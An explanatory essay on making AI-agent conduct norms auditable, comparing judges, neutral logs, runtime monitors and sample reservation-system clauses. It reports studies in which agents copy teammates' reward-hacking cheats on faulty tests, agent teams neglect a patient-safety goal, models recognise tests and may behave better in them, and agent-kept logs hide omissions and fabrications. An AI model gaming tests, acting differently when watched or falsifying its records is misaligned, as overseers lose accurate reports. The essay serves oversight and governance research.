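The judge with 85% accuracy finds most of the 100 breaches, but about 19 of every 20 agents it accuses did nothing wrong. In the simulations, half the agents were bad. If half the interactions were likewise breaches, 85% of the judge's flags would be correct. A judge that works well in a test with many bad agents could therefore be a poor basis for penalties in an ordinary market.

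A second judge could review every flag. If its errors were independent of the first judge's, about 72 real breaches and 223 false flags would remain, so about a quarter of the flags would be correct. Language models probably share many errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The flags still help choose which cases a person should examine, because 1,570 are easier to review than 10,000. They can also show that one company's agents break the rule more often than another's. With the same judge, a company whose agents never broke the rule would get about 150 flags in 1,000 interactions, and one whose agents broke it a tenth of the time would get about 220. An auditor could notice the difference without being able to prove any single breach, provided the judge's error rate was known and was the same for both companies.

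A more precise norm can make a judge unnecessary. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) writes each norm as a formula that labels a state and the agents' actions as either "safe" or "violate". One such norm limits inequality, as measured by a standard index. The system keeps a tamper-evident log, identifies the agents most responsible for a violation, and changes their rewards or behaviour.

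In simulations of up to 500 agents, the system lowered the share of compromised interactions in 96% of the conditions compared, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. These agents learned by trial and reward and were not language models. Alqithami's main theorem guarantees only that the long-run share of compromised interactions stays below 100%, so a share of 99% would satisfy it. Expressing norms as formulas makes breaches easier to identify but doesn't by itself prevent them, and there is no agreed formula for what counts as a deceptive advertisement.

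### How cheating spreads through a shared record

Agents with access to a shared record can learn from each other's breaches. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code that recognised particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

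In the team experiments, agents could read a file containing their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The rates below come from several experiments, all with the same model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
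| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but detecting cheats after the fact didn't stop other agents from copying them. A third of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated.

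Vaid's preferred explanation is that agents treated the "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. But the record also contained working code, which they may simply have copied. When Vaid removed the labels and kept the general statement about acceptance, 74 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 with the labels. Both explanations are probably partly right.

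The timing of a warning mattered. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the existing cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents stayed silent, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds; when they posted warnings, it ended at 12%. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

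Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't settle which company's models are more resistant, because Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5.

The agents worked in teams on a single kind of task, so it is unclear how far the results apply to competitors in a reservation system. The results still complicate the case for shared logs. Auditors need a full record of what each agent did, but other agents may not. A reservation system could let auditors see every breach while hiding the method from agents that might copy it. Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading, but recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

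The experiments also show how much a precise rule helps a checker. It is much easier to determine whether code names a particular test input than whether an advertisement is deceptive. Vaid's software looked for cheats in the submitted code, and language models that didn't know which condition an agent was in then reviewed the results. In the first experiment, 78% of the software's flags were correct. After Vaid revised the software, more than 99% were correct in the next six experiments.

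### Who is responsible in a team

Agents can also neglect a duty because each one treats it as someone else's. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same Claude model. In each team, a manager divided a piece of software into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders.

One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, the software had to treat at least 27, for an average cost of

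(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents couldn't meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one they gave up.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. The ranking changed on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender whose safety goal was to limit misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. An auditor who tested only single agents could not have predicted either result.

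Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders who each had one part were less likely to run the complete software, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. The explanation is weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

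The researchers tried many remedies. Group chats, mutual reviews and telling every coder to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked with several models but not all. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work also worked with several but not all, though it helped only modestly on the sepsis task. The specification seems to have made coders more cautious without making them check the complete software more often.

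Combining the two remedies worked most reliably. It brought the teams up to the single agents' level on the sepsis task and close to it on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they used another Claude model to label what the agents did in each run. That model had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

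If a norm says "everyone is responsible for safety" or "agents should be considerate of each other", an auditor can't tell who failed to act. Naming a safety lead fixes this, but the norm also needs to specify the lead's duty. A checkable version would be "the safety lead MUST run the complete software on the test data before delivery and MUST record the share of sepsis cases missed". An auditor could then check the trace to see whether the lead did this.

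These teams had one owner, who could appoint a lead. If a hotel's agent and a travel company's agent worked on the same booking, the two companies would have to agree in advance which agent confirms that the guest has a room.

### Tests that a model recognises

The UK AI Security Institute replayed a hacking scenario and reported in October 2026, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that newer Claude models were more likely than older ones to say they were being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so an agent could pass a conformance test run by an honest, competent auditor and still break the same rule at work.

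OpenAI says its models should act as though the side effects of their actions are real, even when they are probably in a simulation or an evaluation, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. A test alone can't show whether a model follows this rule, because the auditor also needs to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

Auditors can make tests harder to recognise. Cloudflare, for example, set up unlisted websites to test whether Perplexity followed robots.txt. The operator of a reservation system could send an occasional urgent request from an account that looks like any other travel company's, and time how long the hotel's agent takes to release the record. The operator could then compare those times with the agent's response times for real requests in the same log. If the agent meets the 2-second limit in announced tests but often misses it on ordinary days,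 the operator has evidence of a breach without needing to know whether the agent recognised the tests.

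## Which conduct norms can be audited, and where

The operator of a reservation system can time a hotel's agent because it controls both the log and the clock. In most of the other cases, an auditor can observe less. The table compares them by what determines whether anyone can establish a breach, and by the consequences of a breach.

| Case | What triggers the duty | How exact the duty is | What identifies a party | Who holds the record | What a breach costs |
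|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Risk of collision | Exact roles, but vague timing | Radio identity | Each ship, and anyone who receives its broadcasts | A share of the liability after a collision, otherwise usually nothing |
| Aircraft with TCAS II | A message from the other aircraft | Exact direction and deadline | 24-bit address | Both aircraft and ground stations | Certification for the manufacturer, safety for a crew that ignores an advisory |
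| Drone flight planning | An overlap between two plans | Exact, though some duties apply only 95% of the time | Provider's credentials | Shared index and both providers | Rejection of the flight, or failure to gain approval |
| Internet congestion | A lost packet | Exact for Reno, loose for "TCP-friendly" | Network address | Mainly the sender | Usually nothing |
| robots.txt | A request for a listed page | Exact | A name anyone can copy | The website | Blocking, occasionally a lawsuit |
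| FIPA's language | Sending a message | Exact, but about beliefs | Sender named in the message | The agents' owners | Nothing, because no test exists |
| Agent2Agent | A change in a task's state | Exact for finished tasks, no deadlines | Agent card, with optional signature | Each side keeps what it chooses | No penalty in the protocol |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Often the model's own judgement | Ranges from exact to vague | The operator's account | The operator | No penalty an outsider can impose |

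### Why some rules are easier to audit

When two ships or aircraft meet, both crews can work out their roles from the same physical positions, and an investigator can reconstruct those positions later. Agents in a business system have no such shared facts unless the system provides them, for example by allowing only one lock on each record at a time.

A short list of possible messages also makes auditing easier. A TCAS message restricts the other aircraft to climbing or descending, whereas an A2A client can refuse a charge in any wording. But a short list isn't enough if the messages' definitions depend on the sender's beliefs, as FIPA's did.

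TCAS units coordinate so reliably because they are certified equipment, but pilots follow the resulting advisories much less reliably. An agent that runs on a language model is more like the pilot than the TCAS unit, because it can pass a test and then respond differently in ordinary use. The software that grants locks is a better candidate for certification than the agent.

Repeated dealings discourage breaches only if the parties can recognise each other. Drone providers in the same suburb meet every day under their own credentials, but a crawler can return to a website under a new name. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes unique agent identifiers partly because an agent can't build a reputation without one.

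The last cause is a neutral record keeper. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an agent's own log can't replace one. An agent that took only permitted actions in March could have the same log as an agent that also took a forbidden action and left it out. An auditor who has only the log can't tell these cases apart, and so can't certify that the agent complied. Signatures don't help, because they protect only the entries that exist. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a tamper-proof log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

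Several of these causes usually occur together, so eight cases can't show how much each one contributes. But the operator of a business system can, without outside help, introduce a neutral log and a short list of messages, so these are the obvious place to start.

### Four sample clauses

The clauses below apply to agents from different companies that share a reservation system. An operator independent of those companies keeps the system's log and clock, and each agent has its own identifier, registered to a company. An auditable rule needs an identifiable party, a trustworthy record, an observable trigger, and a duty whose breach someone can determine. These arrangements provide the first two, so each clause must supply the other two.

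The yielding clause extends the earlier 2-second rule:

> When the system delivers a request for a record, the agent holding the lock MUST release it within 2 seconds. If a payment on the record is in progress, the agent MUST instead reply "busy" within 2 seconds and release the lock within 30 seconds of the request. If two agents each hold a record the other has requested, only the agent whose request the system logged later has to release its lock, and its own request lapses. For 10 seconds after releasing a lock, an agent MUST NOT request any record held by the agent that received it.

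The trigger is a delivery that the system logs, and every duty has a time limit. The third sentence adds the missing tie-break, so two agents can no longer swap records forever. An agent can still abuse the payment exception by making many small payments, but the clause limits each delay to 30 seconds.

A company could also use two agents, one to release the record and another to request it back immediately. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in which one person creates many false identities to undermine a network. Its remedy is identity binding, which links each agent to a person or company. The 10-second wait could then apply to all of a company's agents.

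The deconfliction clause divides up the work in advance:

> Before its first edit to a booking, an agent MUST register the fields it will change. The system MUST reject a registration that overlaps another company's current registration. An agent MUST NOT change a field it has not registered. A registration lapses after 10 minutes without an edit.

An edit triggers the norm, and every edit passes through the system, so the operator could block a forbidden edit as well as log it. But an agent can comply with the norm and still register every field it might want. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The 10-minute limit helps, although an agent can renew its claim with a trivial edit every nine minutes.

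The clause also misses conflicts between fields. The travel company's agent may change only the date and the hotel's agent only the room, but the new room may be unavailable on the new date.

The handoff clause makes an acknowledgement the moment when responsibility passes:

> An agent offered a task MUST answer "accepted" or "declined" within 10 seconds. Once the system logs "accepted", that agent's company is responsible for the task, even if the agent passes it on. Before the task's deadline, the agent MUST log either "completed", with the number of a booking that matches the task's guest and date, or "returned". If it logs "returned", responsibility goes back to the company that offered the task.

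The logged offer triggers both duties, and each has a deadline. The invented confirmation in the A2A example would fail an audit because the system would contain no matching booking. An agent could still defeat the purpose by accepting every task, which keeps the work from competitors, and returning most of it just before the deadline. An earlier deadline for returns would give the first company time to find someone else. The log would show how often each agent returned tasks, but an honest agent that took on difficult bookings might also have a high return rate.

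The refusal clause covers both declining a request and telling another agent to stay out:

> An agent that refuses a request MUST log the refusal within 5 seconds, with a reason from the published list. It MUST NOT refuse a request for a room that the system shows as free at the requested price, unless its company has already filed a notice that it does not deal with the requesting company. An agent that tells another to stay out of a record MUST give an end time no more than 10 minutes away.

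The request triggers the first two duties, and the agent's own stay-out message triggers the third. An auditor can check "no room available" against the bookings. However, the hotel's agent could make that reason true by taking the room off sale just before it refuses. The hotel could also file a notice against a travel company only because the company competes with the hotel's own website.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, suggest a narrower right of refusal for platforms on which agents operate users' own accounts. A platform could not exclude such an agent merely for being automated if the agent met verifiable requirements, such as user authorisation and rate limits, but it could exclude one that failed them. If the refusal clause adopted this approach, the hotel's notice would have to identify which requirement the travel company's agent failed, and an auditor could check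 that without knowing the hotel's motive.

### What the clauses keep and lose

Deadlines, acknowledgements and named responsibility can be audited because the system itself logs an entry for each. For example, an auditor can establish that a hotel's agent accepted a task at 10:04, that the hotel was then responsible for it, and that the noon deadline passed without a booking.

Good faith cannot be audited from the records, because an agent that holds a record for 30 seconds to obstruct a competitor leaves the same log as one whose payment is slow. True reasons cannot be audited either, as the example of the room taken off sale shows. The same applies to adequate effort, since an agent that tried one hotel before returning a task may look the same as one that tried forty. A drafter could require at least three attempts, but the agent could choose three hotels it knows are full. According to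 Zhao, the records also cannot be used to check rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information".

An operator can detect some of the conduct that the clauses miss by looking for patterns across interactions. If one company's agents take 29 seconds to answer a competitor and 3 seconds to answer anyone else, the operator has good reason to question the company, even though no single delay was a breach. The operator could also use the pattern to amend the clause.

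An auditor can prove some breaches more easily than compliance. In Zhao's terms, one authenticated exception contradicts a claim such as "our agents followed the rule throughout March", but supporting the claim requires evidence that the record captured every relevant action. The reservation system can provide that evidence for locks and edits, because both happen only there. It can't provide it for refusals, which an agent might send by email. If a necessary record is missing, the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor should name the missing record so that the companies can keep it next time.

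### Where an auditor can check

The same agent can be checked at five points, which differ in what they reveal and in whose permission the auditor needs.

| Checking point | What it shows | What it misses | Who must grant access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message boundary, where agents exchange messages | Format, order, acknowledgements and deadlines | Whether a message is true, and anything sent another way | Either company for its own copy, both for a comparison |
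| Test rig | Responses to chosen situations, including rare ones | Behaviour when the agent doesn't suspect a test | Every company whose agent takes part |
| Neutral coordinator, such as the reservation system | Locks, edits and requests from all sides | Reasons, and work outside the system | The coordinator, under terms that companies accept when they join |
| Runtime monitor inside one company | Each action and its inputs, before the action runs | The other company's side | The company that runs the agent |
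| Incident inquiry | Logs, instructions and software versions from several companies | Whatever nobody recorded or reported | Every company involved, usually under a contract or law |

Comparing records from two points can reveal a discrepancy that neither record shows alone. In a teaching example that Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The log passes every integrity check, so an auditor would miss the extra email without the gateway's records. The auditor still can't attribute that email to the agent, because a person may have used the account. Separate identifiers for people and agents would have shown which of them sent it.

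Test rigs require competitors to cooperate. According to a 2025 essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, no framework yet requires or enables AI laboratories to test how their agents interact. The essay suggests neutral test environments. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to be an obstacle and think governments could help. Testing the four clauses requires less cooperation, because companies could connect their agents to a dummy reservation system without revealing how the agents work.

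Runtime monitoring is fast enough for these clauses. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor that checked each tool call before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The monitor blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent acted, but not the full chain of agents that had delegated the task. AAIF's *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production* recommends that a log also connect each action to its result, the information the agent received and the policy that allowed the action.

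An incident inquiry can obtain the most evidence, but only after something has gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools for investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds messages between agents and connections to other agents to this list. Researchers have not settled what an incident report must contain, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the purpose of these reports as an open question.

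Investigators can recover little if the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes. In their main tests, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, but agent-level attribution was below 25% when the researchers removed all identifiers. Knowing who wrote a message doesn't show whether the writer followed a rule.

Companies may use AI agents as auditors at any of these points. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models a panel of auditors built on the same underlying system. Such auditors tend to miss the same faults, so beyond a certain point adding more of them barely helps. The paper's proposed protocol therefore grades each auditor's independence and requires a named human to sign the audit opinion.

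The neutral coordinator is the best place to begin an audit because it has both sides' messages and can make auditor access a condition of joining. In an open environment without a coordinator, an auditor may have only one company's copy of the messages.

### Precise rules, goals or liability

Researchers disagree about how much of this conduct a standard should specify. Some favour clear norms early. Hammond and colleagues want norms that are "both legible and enforceable", and one of their experiments shows why. They trained one driving model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another by moving left, as in India. The rules were incompatible, and together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. SIPRI also calls for behavioural norms between agents, and warns that adding safeguards after a technology has spread is often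 expensive.

In the same experiment, models without the special training failed in only 2 of 40 simulations, so precise rules that differ between companies can be worse than no rules. This is evidence against letting each vendor write its own rules, but not against a shared rule. Hammond and colleagues also expect better communication to solve many coordination problems, so precise rules are most useful when agents have no time to talk, as with a 2-second lock.

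Others prefer to set a goal and ask the developer for evidence that the system meets it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for this approach in decisions about deploying advanced AI, though not for conduct between agents. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. This approach suits a fast-changing field that regulators understand poorly, and it draws on the developer's expertise. A goal such as "do not obstruct other companies' bookings" would also cover the small payments and last-second returns that the four clauses permit.

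Setting only a goal works less well for yielding, because yielding involves two parties. Two shipping companies could each present good evidence for their own software and still choose distances at which both ships manoeuvre. A safety case is better suited to matters within one company's control, such as how its agent recovers from an error. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which supports safety cases, also suggests using specific rules where regulators understand the risks and replacing safety cases with rules over time. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it as separate questions, so an industry body could write the exact time limits under a regulator's broader goal.

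A third approach is to have no conduct standard and rely on identity, liability and reputation. A company that must pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to prevent it, so nobody has to predict every encounter. Chan and colleagues describe much of what this would need, including agent IDs, incident reports, payments held by a third party, and ways to undo an agent's actions. AI Frontiers, a newsletter, argues for stricter identification when an agent's actions have larger consequences, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* predicts that private companies will build most of this infrastructure but will probably lack enough incentive to make it secure, fair and interoperable.

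Identity is also where the field has made the most progress. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the strongest convergence there and reports that tools for detecting and remedying harm are less mature. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing unregistered agents by placing marked text where an agent will read it and having the AI vendor search for the mark.

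However, identifying an agent's owner doesn't establish that the owner did anything wrong. Hammond and colleagues point out that neither the developer nor the user may be liable for a harm if neither intended it or should reasonably have expected it. A conduct standard would help a court decide what the developer or user should have expected. Lawsuits are also impractical for small harms, since nobody will sue over a 30-second delay, even if it happens a thousand times.

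Reputation can mislead too. Chan and colleagues cite a study of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices. The study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan and colleagues call infrastructure "a platform for policies and norms" and don't advocate it as a substitute for rules.

The three approaches suit different parts of an encounter, so they conflict less than they appear to. Time limits and tie-breaks need a shared rule, since neither company can choose them alone. Goals suit what happens inside each company. Liability is the fallback for serious harm that nobody foresaw, and it works better when a rule has already established who was responsible.

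### The risk of freezing bad practice

Critics of early standards can point to the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic. Under this protocol, any network can claim to have a route to any other, and nobody can verify the claim. Chan and colleagues recount how a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country in 2008 accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version, partly because the benefits appear only once enough of them switch.

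This is a good argument for caution, but waiting doesn't avoid the problem. Practices become hard to change because many people depend on them, whether or not a committee approved them. Google's BBR, for example, spread before any standard for it existed. If nobody writes a rule for yielding, the behavior of the most popular agents may become the rule without any input from their competitors. Hammond and colleagues think minimum standards for interoperability could be crucial in avoiding this kind of lock-in.

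A standard can also be easier to change. Its drafters could put the time limits in an annex with an expiry date and require each log entry to include the version of the rule in force. Old and new versions could run side by side, as TCAS II and ACAS Xa can because ACAS Xa keeps TCAS II's messages. A reservation system could change a 30-second limit overnight once its members agreed, whereas the correction to TCAS II took years to reach aircraft. Reaching agreement would take longer, so before adopting the first version, the members should decide who can change the limits.
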